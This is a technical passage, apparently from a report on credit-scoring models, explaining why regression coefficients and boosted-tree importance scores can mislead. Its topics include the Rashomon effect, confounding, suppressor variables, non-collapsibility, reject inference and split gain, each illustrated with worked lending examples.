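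Both penalties pull coefficients towards zero. The developer chooses how strongly, usually by testing accuracy on held-out records. A reported coefficient of 0.017 may be an estimate of 0.02 that the penalty has shrunk, and the ordinary standard errors no longer describe its uncertainty. The penalty also depends on units. When utilisation is measured as a fraction, its coefficient of 2.0 adds 2.0² = 4 to the ridge penalty, but when it is measured as a percentage, the equivalent coefficient of 0.02 adds only 0.0004. Developers therefore standardise the inputs first, which makes the coefficients depend again on the make-up of the portfolio.

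Developers' judgement can also alter the coefficients. In a comment published with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley described what his employer, Fair, Isaac (now FICO), called score engineering. Its developers shrank the weights of some characteristics towards zero and expanded others to compensate for known weaknesses in the data. This may well have made the scores more robust, but a reader of the finished scorecard could not tell which weights came from the data and which from the developers' adjustments.

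### Choosing inputs, and p-values afterwards

Most software prints a p-value beside each coefficient. This is the probability that, if the true coefficient were zero, the estimate would be at least as far from zero as the one obtained. The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the inputs before looking at the data, but in practice developers start with many candidate inputs and keep those that do well.

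If a developer tests 100 candidate inputs that have nothing to do with default, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. If the developer keeps those five and refits the model, the printout will show five small p-values and omit the other 95 inputs. It is sounder to choose the inputs on one part of the data and estimate the coefficients on another.

The inputs selected as important can also change from sample to sample. An earlier analysis of the hepatitis data had picked out four. Breiman recounts that the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron drew 500 random resamples of the patients and ran a similar selection on each. None of the four inputs was selected in more than 60% of the resamples. Breiman traced part of the problem to the 12th and 17th inputs, which were so highly correlated that a resample tended to select one or the other. But when he deleted one of the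 pair, the logistic regression's results for the remaining inputs hardly changed, and they still didn't show that the 12th input alone could predict better than all 19 together (15.7% misclassified instead of 17.4%).

Some of this instability is unsurprising with only 155 patients. A lender with 100,000 borrowers will get steadier results for a handful of distinct inputs. But lenders also use far more inputs, and Hoadley's account of a real scorecard suggests that a large sample doesn't make p-values a good guide to which weights to keep. He had 36 characteristics, each divided into ranges. Models using 27 to 36 of them performed equally well on test data, so he chose the smallest, which had 162 weights. Only one weight had a p-value below 0.05, though chance alone would produce about eight if none of them mattered. Deleting every insignificant weight would therefore have removed almost the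 entire model. Yet this "Fat Scorecard" outperformed a more traditional, thinner one on the original test sample and on three more taken one, two and three years later.

Hoadley wanted good predictions, and many weak, overlapping inputs can produce them jointly even if no test can confirm the contribution of any single one. The scorecard's overall success therefore doesn't help a compliance officer defend one particular weight as a fact about borrowers.

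Better search methods remove one source of arbitrariness. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, warn that the lasso can give poor solutions when many inputs are highly correlated, and they search for the best small model directly. Their program splits the possible selections into groups and discards any group that provably cannot contain the best one. On synthetic data with 500 inputs correlated at 0.9, it took about 72 minutes to find the best ten-input logistic regression and prove it was the best. Three other solvers did not finish within three hours. The runner-up may still fit almost as well, and the program can also list all the selections that come close.

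### Curves and interactions the formula leaves out

So far we have assumed that the formula has the right shape. Suppose instead that utilisation makes no difference up to 50%, and that each point above this adds 0.04 to the log-odds. A regression that allows only a straight line would give a coefficient of roughly 0.02 if borrowers were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The coefficient would be closer to zero for a lender whose customers mostly use little of their credit, and would approach 0.04 for one whose customers mostly run high balances. These coefficients would differ even though the relationship between utilisation and the log-odds was the same for all three lenders. A small standard error wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures only how precisely a lender has estimated its own best straight line.

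An omitted interaction has a similar effect. If a point of utilisation adds 0.01 for people with clean records and 0.04 for people with a missed payment, a single coefficient of 0.02 lies between the two values and is correct for neither group. It depends on the lender's mix of the two groups, so it can change as the customer base changes.

Developers test for such errors, but Breiman considered the usual tests weak. He simulated a regression with seven inputs and added controlled amounts of curvature. Standard tests of fit did not reject the straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Plotting the prediction errors also helps little when there are many inputs. Breiman reports that William Cleveland, a founder of the technique, admitted in 1993 that it could not uncover a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. Comparing the regression with a boosted model on held-out records,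 as in the previous section's example, is a stronger check because the trees can find curves and interactions that nobody thought to test for.

Scorecards handle most curves by cutting inputs into ranges, but they don't automatically handle interactions. Hoadley assumed his Fat Scorecard must be missing some and tried adding adjustments for many overlapping groups of customers. None improved its performance on test data. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built earlier on the same data. So a purely additive formula can be good enough, at least on that dataset. Hoadley thought this might be because some characteristics were standing in for interactions that the formula left out. If so, their weights reflect more than the characteristics themselves, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

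### Many models, equally good

Overlapping inputs are one case of what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different formulas often predict about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and in his experience there are usually many five-input equations whose error is within 1% of the lowest. Each implies that different inputs matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that an analyst could not determine which of the models had generated the data.

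Dong and Rudin (2019) note in *Variable Importance Clouds* that the set of near-best logistic regressions with the same inputs is convex, which means that the average of any two is also near-best. They approximate this set with an ellipsoid by sampling sets of coefficients around the best one and keeping those whose loss is within a chosen tolerance. With the two bureaus' measures of utilisation, the ellipsoid would be long and thin, stretching in the direction in which one coefficient rises as the other falls.

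This set differs from a standard error, which shrinks as the lender collects data on more borrowers, whereas a tolerance of 1% stays at 1% until somebody changes it. With enough data, a lender could establish that coefficients of 0.05 and −0.03 fit better than 0.01 and 0.01. The improvement might still be too small to matter, and then the lender would be free to use either pair.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on an input by shuffling that input among the cases and dividing the model's loss afterwards by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the input, and 2 means that shuffling it doubles the loss. They then find the lowest and highest ratios among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For either bureau's measure of utilisation, the range would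 start at about 1, because a good model can use the other bureau's measure instead. If the range for an input starts well above 1, no good model in the class can do without that input. This is a much stronger finding than a large coefficient in one model, although it holds only for the class and the tolerance the analyst picked.

The choice of model can also change decisions. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied linear models that predict whether defendants will be rearrested. On one dataset of 5,380 people with 18 inputs, the best model had an error rate of 32.7%. Switching to another model with an error rate at most one percentage point higher could change the predictions for 17% of people. For 44%, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction. Two of the models printed in the paper match in error rate on both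 the fitting and the test data, but the weight for being 25 or younger is 0.5 in one and 10.3 in the other.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical scorecard. Marx and colleagues chose coefficients to minimise the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions, which constrains the coefficients less than maximum likelihood does. When they instead varied the ridge and lasso penalties over 1,100 logistic regressions, the 17% fell to 7% and the 44% to 10%, although they warn that this cruder search misses many competing models. The figures are also for rearrest, which is hard to predict, and models that make more errors can disagree more often. Two models can give opposite answers about someone only if one of them is wrong, so if one errs on 7% of cases and the other on 8%, they can disagree on at most 15%. If both err on a third, the limit is two thirds. When a lender refuses everyone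 with a predicted risk above 20%, its models can disagree on more applicants than its default rate suggests, because many of the people refused would have repaid and each of those refusals is an error.

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, Cavus (2026) used automated software to fit up to 20 models to each of nine public credit datasets, which had between 1,000 and about 250,000 records. The models were of several kinds, including boosted trees and elastic-net logistic regression. Depending on the dataset, between 45% and 100% of them came within 5% of the best AUC. That margin is generous, because if the best model had an AUC of 0.85, one with 0.81 would qualify, and few banks would call those equally good. Still, the result shows that a loose standard of "about as accurate" leaves a great deal of choice between models.

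Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) show in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* that models can agree on every yes-or-no decision and still assign conflicting risks to the same person. If a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, the rates that approved applicants pay may therefore depend on which of several equally defensible models it uses.

Near-best models can still resemble each other in some respects. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, a 2023 paper on models that add up a separate curve for each input, plots 100 such models for each of two medical datasets. Many of the curves follow similar patterns, with some variation. A validator needs no specialised mathematics to check how much the near-best versions of a scorecard differ. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) removes one input from a good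 model, tries each unused input in its place, and keeps every swap that leaves the loss within a tolerance. Its usual tolerance of 30% is far too loose for this purpose, but a validator could set it at 1% and see which coefficients persist across the models kept.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see having many good models mostly as an opportunity, because a developer can often meet other requirements, such as monotonicity, without losing accuracy. A lender could use that freedom to choose a scorecard in which every coefficient has the expected sign. That scorecard would be easier to review and might well be the right choice, but its signs would partly reflect the lender's selection and so be weaker evidence of how borrowers behave.

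## Do coefficients show what causes the outcome?

In the example model, an applicant whose card utilisation is ten points higher has log-odds of default 0.2 higher, if the other inputs are the same. The coefficient describes a causal effect only if getting people to use ten points less of their credit would lower their log-odds by 0.2. A lender could estimate the coefficient very precisely from a million loans and still not know whether it would, because that depends on why some borrowers use more of their credit than others.

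### What a causal reading requires

Suppose a lender picked some borrowers at random and paid off part of their card debt. Apart from chance differences, they would otherwise resemble the remaining borrowers, so any later difference in defaults would come from the payment. In loan records, card debt isn't assigned at random. People who lose their jobs tend to run up card debt and also to default, so if the model has no input for job loss, utilisation will get a positive coefficient even if card debt does no harm by itself. Job loss is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome. The 0.02 would be a causal effect only if the other inputs accounted for all such confounding.

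The formula must also have the right shape, and the selection of records must not depend on unrecorded signs of risk. For the coefficient to capture the whole effect of utilisation, the model must leave out anything that utilisation changes. *Regression and Causality* (2020) lists collapsibility as its ninth assumption, which odds ratios fail even in a perfect experiment.

A causal claim also has to specify how the input changes. Utilisation falls when someone pays down a card from savings, moves the balance to a loan at another bank, or gets a higher limit from the card issuer. The example model treats all three alike, but they are unlikely to have the same effect on the person's ability to repay.

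Epidemiologists who want a causal estimate usually pick one input, the exposure, and choose the others to remove confounding. The exposure's coefficient may then estimate its total effect, though *Reflection on modern methods* stresses that the estimate is only as good as the causal assumptions behind it. A scorecard developer instead picks inputs that predict default. Some of the scorecard's coefficients might still estimate causal effects, but the fitting procedure doesn't make that likely, and the printout wouldn't show which ones do.

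### One regression, several causal questions

Even when the analyst has measured every confounder, the coefficients in one model generally measure different kinds of causal effect. Suppose the developer adds monthly income in thousands to the example model and gets a coefficient of −0.10. Suppose also that an extra thousand a month leads people to borrow less on their cards, which lowers their utilisation by five points and the log-odds by another 0.10. The total effect of the extra income is then about −0.20, but the income coefficient shows only half of it because it compares people with the same utilisation.

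*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes the mistake of reading every coefficient in a model as a total effect. The name refers to the table in which medical papers usually list their adjusted estimates. In the paper's example, researchers study whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, and they adjust for smoking and age because both may affect infection and stroke. If these causal assumptions are right, the coefficient of HIV is its total effect. The coefficient of smoking is only its direct effect, so it leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The coefficient of age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV. Many readers would take all three for total effects because they appear in one column and each is "adjusted" for the others.

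An unmeasured cause can add bias to some coefficients and not others. Westreich and Greenland add a factor that affects smoking and stroke but has no separate effect on HIV. The HIV coefficient is still sound, because the model already includes smoking. The smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of the unmeasured factor. The age coefficient is also biased, even though the factor is unrelated to age.

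The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose missed payments have two causes, inexperience with credit (which a short file indicates) and an unstable income that nobody recorded. Someone with a twenty-year file and a missed payment is probably not inexperienced, so an unstable income is the more likely explanation. Among applicants with the same number of missed payments, those with long files will tend to have less stable incomes, so the coefficient of −0.05 will understate how much experience protects people. Missed payments are a collider, a common effect of two causes, and including a collider in a model links its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated.

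Interactions can be misread in the same way. In an earlier example, high utilisation mattered mainly after a missed payment. A term added for this might describe past borrowers accurately, but Westreich and Greenland show that an unmeasured factor can produce such a pattern on its own. If that factor is unstable income, clearing someone's record of missed payments would not make their card debt less risky.

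Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each total effect. In their first example, the model for the effect of HIV would include all three inputs, the model for smoking would include smoking and age, and the model for age would include only age. Alternatively, a researcher can report one model and label the secondary estimates as direct effects, although these can be strange quantities. The direct effect of age describes people who grow older while their smoking and HIV status are held fixed. The −0.05 for file age similarly describes an extra year of credit history in which utilisation doesn't change and the applicant has no opportunity to miss a payment.

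Separate models are no use for scoring, because the lender needs one prediction that draws on everything it knows. A compliance officer can still avoid the fallacy by not presenting a scorecard's coefficients as a list of effects. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, goes further and says the coefficients of the adjusting inputs are not worth reporting. That advice suits a study with one exposure, but a scorecard has no designated exposure, so following it would mean reporting no coefficients, and a validator needs them to check the calculation. Westreich and Greenland also warn that researchers who want a tidy table can end up choosing a less flexible and less valid model. The same worry reasonably applies to lenders who keep a straight-line formula because it is easy to present.

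### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some inputs earn a large coefficient without being related to the outcome at all. Suppose the credit bureau records card balances on an arbitrary day of the month, and that utilisation climbs by one point a day from payday until the next pay arrives. Reported utilisation is then the applicant's payday utilisation, which predicts default, plus the number of days since payday, which doesn't. The best formula would contain

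0.02 × reported utilisation − 0.02 × days since payday

An applicant with 80% utilisation reported twenty days after payday gets 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, the same as an applicant with 60% reported on payday. This is correct because both have the same payday utilisation. But anyone who reads the −0.02 coefficient as a fact about borrowers will wrongly conclude that people become safer as the month goes on. The default rate is the same for every reporting day.

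Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Unlike with the two bureaus' overlapping measures in the previous section, here we can estimate both coefficients precisely from the data, and a larger sample would only confirm the coefficient of −0.02.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) drew attention to the problem in brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus interference such as a heartbeat, and a second picks up only the interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are +1 and −1, which makes the two sensors look equally important. In another example, the first measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear combination has a correlation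 of 0.92 with the outcome and gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

Their remedy is to convert the weights into what they call a pattern. With a single output, this amounts to taking the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) ÷ variance of the output

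In the payday example, the model's log-odds depend on payday utilisation, which is unrelated to the reporting day. Days since payday therefore has a pattern value of exactly zero, and reported utilisation has a positive one. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights have the same signs as the patterns and an analyst can interpret them directly, but credit inputs are usually correlated.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 inputs each, in which they knew where the signal was. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. A lasso penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, while the converted patterns reached at least 0.96. The misleading weights were also stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. The conditions were deliberately unfavourable, with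 interference making up 60% of the data and the signal 10%.

A scorecard built on weights of evidence, unlike a regression on raw inputs, cannot use a pure suppressor. If default rates are the same for every reporting day, each range of days has a weight of evidence of zero, so reporting day adds nothing to the score. This avoids the misleading coefficient but also loses the correction, so the scorecard has to treat the applicant with 80% late in the month as riskier than the one with 60% on payday.

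Later work from the same group used the example to criticize readable models in general. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) accept an input as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. They prove that the weights of the best linear model violate this requirement when the noise in two inputs is correlated. Permutation importance, the accuracy lost when an analyst shuffles an input's values, violates it too, so switching to boosted trees and their importance scores would not help. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the notion that linear models are easy to interpret.

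That conclusion is too broad, because the formula with −0.02 for days since payday is easy to read as a formula, and a validator can find out what the term is for by asking. The cases show only that it is a mistake to read each term separately as a fact about borrowers.

Critics have also argued that suppressors may rarely have large weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain and trained linear classifiers on them. Electrodes without a signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, and these false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. But the study did not vary how noise was correlated across electrodes, and this correlation is what creates suppressors. Default is also hard to predict, so credit data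 may be closer to the weak-signal cases where the false positives appeared.

Another criticism is that patterns do not explain the model. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the conversion depends on the weights only through the predictions. The paper describes two models trained to estimate people's ages from brain scans, each forced to ignore large and very different parts of the brain. Both predicted well, and their patterns looked almost the same, highlighting areas that one model or the other had never used. Similarly, an analyst could compute a pattern value for income in the example lending model, which does not use income, and the value would probably not be zero. That may be worth knowing about borrowers, but a bank could not give income as a factor in the decision.

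Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the method to single predictions from nonlinear models. They fit a simple linear model around the case in question, then regress the inputs on the linear model's output. They used that output instead of the true outcome to stay faithful to the model being explained. The explanation still concerns which inputs move with the prediction, so the objection about unused inputs seems to apply here too.

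Patterns don't establish causes either, at least in lending. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, distinguish experiments in which a stimulus comes before the brain activity from those in which the activity comes before a response. If researchers assign the stimulus at random, brain activity that varies with it must be its effect. When a model's inputs come before the outcome, as they do in a credit application, neither weights nor patterns can prove that an input causes the outcome.

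Suppose unrecorded job loss raises both utilisation and defaults, while card debt itself does no harm. Both inputs in the payday example would then have nonzero coefficients, and utilisation would also have a nonzero pattern value, but neither input would cause default. A cause can also have a coefficient of zero, as income would if it affected default only through utilisation. The one firm conclusion Weichwald and colleagues allow is that an input with no relationship to the outcome when considered on its own is not a cause of it, assuming that effects do not exactly cancel out.

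### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Analysts often add an input to a regression and watch whether the other coefficients move. In a linear regression, a coefficient moves (beyond chance) only if the new input is correlated with the old one. In a logistic regression, it can move even when the two inputs are unrelated.

*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (Morris, Walker and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial of 40 patients, 20 at low risk and 20 at high risk. Half of each group gets a treatment that turns out to be harmful.

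| | Risk of death, untreated | Risk of death, treated | Odds ratio | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 10% | 50% | 9 | 40 points |
| High-risk group | 50% | 90% | 9 | 40 points |
| Both groups together | 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 40 points |

The treatment is equally common in both risk groups, so there is no confounding. It multiplies the odds by 9 in each group, but the pooled odds ratio is only 5.4. A logistic regression would give the treatment a coefficient of 2.20 with an input for the risk group and 1.69 without one.

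This happens because log-odds are a curved function of probability. Among untreated patients, the log-odds are −2.20 in one group and 0 in the other, which average −1.10, but the log-odds of their average risk, 30%, are −0.85. Among treated patients, the average log-odds are 1.10 and the log-odds of the average risk are 0.85. Averaging the risks first therefore narrows the gap in log-odds between treated and untreated patients. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason, whereas the difference in risk is collapsible and stays at 40 points.

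Morris and colleagues say that neither odds ratio is biased. The 9 comes from comparing people within the same risk group, and the 5.4 from comparing whole populations split evenly between the two groups. The second ratio would rise to 6 if there were three times as many high-risk as low-risk patients, even though the treatment would work exactly as before.

A bank's model validator therefore can't treat a change in a coefficient as proof that the old model was confounded. If a developer adds job security to a scorecard and the coefficient for missed payments rises from 1.69 to 2.20, the rise could come entirely from non-collapsibility. The standard error may well rise too. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that adjusting for a useful predictor generally makes the odds ratio larger and its estimate less precise, and that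 this once put researchers off adjustment, even though adjustment makes the test for an effect more powerful.

Comparing coefficients between populations raises the same problem. The sociologist Carina Mood warned in 2010 against comparing logistic coefficients across models, samples or groups. Norton and Dowd attribute the problem to variation from factors the model leaves out. If people default when a hidden level of financial strain passes a threshold, logistic regression measures each input's effect on strain relative to the unexplained variation in strain. The same effect therefore gets a smaller coefficient where more variation is unexplained. If missed payments have a coefficient of 0.9 among salaried applicants and 0.6 among the self-employed, they may matter less for the self-employed, or the bank may know less about their finances.

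One alternative is to compare average changes in probability, as Norton and Dowd prefer. In the trial, the average change is 40 percentage points whether or not the model includes the risk group. *Regression and Causality* also advises against using logistic regression to estimate effects on a whole population, and often favors ratios of probabilities. But average changes depend on who is in the population, so two populations can have the same odds ratio and very different average changes. Morris and colleagues recommend neither measure in general. A patient may want to know the effect for people like themselves, while a policymaker may want to know the effect across the whole population.

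Comparing ratios of coefficients also partly avoids this problem. Omitted factors that are unrelated to the inputs shrink all the coefficients by roughly the same proportion, so one missed payment still counts for about as much as 45 points of utilisation.

Non-collapsibility is also a milder problem than confounding, which can easily make a harmful factor look protective. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), non-collapsibility pulls an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, so it cannot reverse the direction of an effect. A reviewer who checks only the signs of the coefficients can therefore ignore it.

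Non-collapsibility affects predictions when a lender recalibrates an old model with a shortcut. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) gives an example with two equal groups whose true risks are 10% and 50%, but for which a model predicts 14.3% and 60%. Multiplying each person's predicted odds by two thirds would correct both groups exactly. The shortcut instead divides the odds of the average observed risk (30%) by the odds of the average prediction (37.1%), which gives a factor of 0.725. The corrected predictions are then 10.8% and 52.1%, still too high. A lender avoids this by refitting the model's constant by maximum likelihood, which makes the predicted defaults add up to the actual number.

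### Repayment records exist only for accepted applicants

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. These missing outcomes distort the coefficients little if the lender based its past decisions only on inputs in the model and the formula has the right shape. But lenders often also used information that isn't in the dataset, such as a loan officer's impression, and the distortion can then be larger.

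Suppose half of all applicants have savings, and officers ask about savings but do not record the answer. If the lender accepted everyone, the default rates would be as follows.

| | With savings | Without savings | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 50% | 35% |

Among all applicants, a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2. But the officers accept everyone with a clean record, and accept people with a missed payment only if they have savings. Both groups of accepted borrowers default at a rate of 20%, so a regression on their records gives missed payments a coefficient of zero. If the lender concludes that missed payments don't matter and replaces its officers with the formula, 35% of the new borrowers with a missed payment will default.

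The coefficient correctly described accepted borrowers, and even a very large sample would have given the same result. Bücker and colleagues' example of loans with a second debtor, from the first section, is similar. Those records also reflect how lenders responded to risks that they could see but that were missing from the model's data.

Lenders sometimes check a model by applying it to people they refused. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used a scorecard built on approved applicants to score 264 rejected ones. It rated none of them low-risk, which the researchers take as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine risk and that the scorecard will work for new applicants. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether the 264 would have repaid. The scorecard agrees with the earlier decisions, but both could be wrong in the same way.

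Another approach, reject inference, assigns likely outcomes to refused applicants and adds them to the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a careful version in which a lasso logistic regression labels only the refused applicants with the most extreme scores, a different kind of model then serves as the scorecard, and the procedure deliberately adds more bad cases than good ones. These precautions limit the damage from overconfident labels, but they can't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. In the savings example, a model fitted to accepted borrowers would predict a 20% default rate for the refused applicants, whose true rate is 50%. Adding extra bad cases moves the estimate in the right direction, but the lender has to guess how many to add.

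The surest remedy is for the lender to make loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Their repayment records would show the 50%, but the lender would lose money on those who defaulted.

### When prediction is enough

A lender can answer most of this by pointing out that a credit score is meant to predict, so its coefficients don't need to be causal. If utilisation signals job loss, including it helps, because the lender wants to know about job loss and has no other way to find out. A suppressor also helps, because it makes the predictions more accurate.

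Much of what a bank has to show its supervisors does not depend on what causes default. The bank can test whether applicants with predictions near 33% default about a third of the time by checking later borrowers, without knowing why anyone defaults. The same is true of whether one model ranks borrowers better than another, and of most of the evidence behind a capital estimate. An adverse action notice also makes no claim about causes of default, so a lender can give utilisation as a reason even if it is only a symptom.

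The answer holds only for applicants who resemble the past borrowers and apply under similar conditions, so selection is a problem for prediction too. Conditions can also change. If the bureau in the payday example began to report every balance on payday but the lender's system kept counting days to the application date, the −0.02 would subtract noise that was no longer there and make the predictions worse. A purely predictive model can fail this way without warning, but a developer who knows why each input is there is more likely to anticipate the failure.

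Accurate prediction is not enough to justify advice to applicants. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses a bank that uses an explanation tool to recommend changes such as a higher salary. People typically assume that such a change would improve the applicant's real chance of repayment as well as the score, but the tool provides no evidence of that. Similarly, the predicted risk of the refused applicant in the first section falls from 33% to 17% when utilisation drops to 35%, but this is not evidence that the real risk would fall. This matters to the bank too, because applicants who follow the advice by moving their card debt to another lender may get a predicted risk of 17% while their real risk stays near 33%.

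Suppose a card issuer notices the positive coefficient for utilisation and raises every customer's limit by half to reduce defaults. The refused applicant's utilisation would drop from 80% to 53%, and the predicted risk from 33% to 23%, though the debt would be unchanged. Defaults might not fall, and could rise if customers borrowed up to their new limits. To justify the policy to a supervisor, the issuer would need a trial that raised limits for a random group of customers, or a study designed specifically to test whether raising limits reduces defaults.

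## What does split-based importance from boosted trees measure?

The importance ranking that takes the least computation to produce for a boosted model is a by-product of training. Each time a tree splits on an input, the software records how much the split improved the fit, then adds up these improvements for each input. Developers usually call this total "gain". It describes how the algorithm used an input to fit data on past borrowers, which can differ considerably from how much the input helps a lender assess new ones.

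### How a split earns gain

In the version of boosting that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe, the algorithm begins each tree by working out two numbers for every past borrower. With the usual measure of error for yes-or-no outcomes, they are

*g* = *p* − *y* and *h* = *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the current predicted probability of default and *y* is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. So *g* is the prediction error with its sign reversed, and *h* is largest for borrowers whose predictions are near 50%.

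For each input, the algorithm then sorts the borrowers by their values and tries a cut between every pair of neighbouring values. (On very large datasets it tries only a selection of cuts, such as the percentiles.) It scores each cut by

gain = ½ × [*G*₁²/(*H*₁ + λ) + *G*₂²/(*H*₂ + λ) − *G*²/(*H* + λ)] − γ

Here *G*₁ and *H*₁ are the sums of *g* and *h* over the borrowers on one side of the cut, *G*₂ and *H*₂ are the sums on the other side, and *G* and *H* are the sums for the whole group. The developer sets λ, which shrinks the tree's outputs much as ridge shrinks coefficients, and γ, a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. The algorithm chooses the cut with the highest gain.

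Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted, and the model starts by predicting 10% for everyone. Each defaulter has a *g* of −0.9, each repayer has 0.1, and everyone has an *h* of 0.09. Of the 200 borrowers with a missed payment, 50 defaulted, so *G*₁ is −30 and *H*₁ is 18. Of the 800 with no missed payments, 50 defaulted, so *G*₂ is 30 and *H*₂ is 72. *G* is zero, so if λ and γ are also zero, the gain from splitting on missed payments is ½ × (50 + 12.5), or 31.25.

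Each leaf's output is −*G*/(*H* + λ), which is +1.67 for the borrowers with a missed payment and −0.42 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm adds a tenth of these amounts to the log-odds. The predictions move from 10% to 11.6% and 9.6%, still far from the actual default rates of 25% and 6.25%. The second tree can therefore split on missed payments again, for a further gain of 23.

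Missed payments have a total gain of 54 across the two trees. But knowing who has missed a payment can improve the fit to these borrowers by at most 26, in the units of the likelihood total that logistic regression maximises, and the first tree improved it by about 6. The total gain is too high because each gain estimates the improvement from a full step, and the model takes only a tenth of that step. A smaller learning rate would spread the same correction over more trees and make the total larger. Only each feature's share of the total gain is worth interpreting, and developers usually report gain that way.

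Random forests have a score similar to gain, called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity. For each feature, it adds up how much the splits on that feature reduce the mix of outcomes within the groups, then averages over the trees. Much of the research on split-based importance used random forests, and most of its findings also apply to boosted trees because both scores are calculated from the improvement made by each split.

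### Gain, split count and cover

Two other scores use the same splits. Split count is the number of times the trees split on an input, and cover, as Adler and Painsky define it, is the number of training cases those splits divide. The three scores can rank the same inputs differently, even in one small tree.

The tree from the first section splits borrowers by whether they have missed a payment. It then splits those who have by whether their utilisation is above 60%, and the rest by whether their file is younger than three years. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 borrowers, 200 have missed a payment. Of these, 40 of the 100 with high utilisation defaulted, as did 10 of the other 100. Among the 800 with no missed payments, 20 of the 200 with young files defaulted, as did 30 of the other 600. If this is the first tree in the model, the scores are as follows.

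| | Missed payments | Card utilisation | Age of file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cover | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Gain | 31.3 | 25.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of gain | 54% | 43% | 4% |

The three features tie on split count. File age scores well above utilisation on cover, because most borrowers have clean records and so reach the split on file age. It scores far below utilisation on gain, because that split does little to separate defaulters from repayers.

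In a large ensemble, split count also favours inputs that a tree can split on repeatedly. A branch can divide borrowers by utilisation at 80%, then 60%, then 45%, but it can split on a yes-or-no bankruptcy flag only once. If ten splits on bankruptcy each produced a gain of 30 and 500 splits on utilisation each produced a gain of 2, utilisation would have the higher total gain (1,000 against 300) and bankruptcy the higher average. A reviewer should ask which one a developer means by "gain".

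None of these scores shows whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The gain formula squares *G*₁ and *G*₂, so a split has the same gain whether the borrowers above the cut are the risky ones or the safe ones. If high utilisation raised the predicted risk in one branch and lowered it in another, both splits would add to utilisation's total.

The scores also have no unit that a lender could apply to a decision. Utilisation's 43% is a share of the improvement in fit, not of anyone's risk, and a lender can't use it to calculate how a prediction would change if utilisation rose by ten points.

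The 43% is the same for every applicant. Utilisation ranks a strong second, yet in this tree it cannot affect the prediction for anyone with a clean record, which is four borrowers in five. The ranking therefore can't explain why a particular person was refused.

### How the order of splits changes the credit

An input's gain can also fall when a model comes to depend on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show this with two small trees that score patients by fever and cough. The same arithmetic applies to a risk score based on whether a borrower has a missed payment (P) and high utilisation (Q). The four combinations of P and Q are equally common, and each tree fits the scores perfectly.

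| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with P only | 0 | 0 |
| Score with Q only | 0 | 10 |
| Score with both | 80 | 90 |
| Input split first | P | Q |
| Gain of P | 400 | 800 |
| Gain of Q | 800 | 625 |
| Q's share of gain | 67% | 44% |

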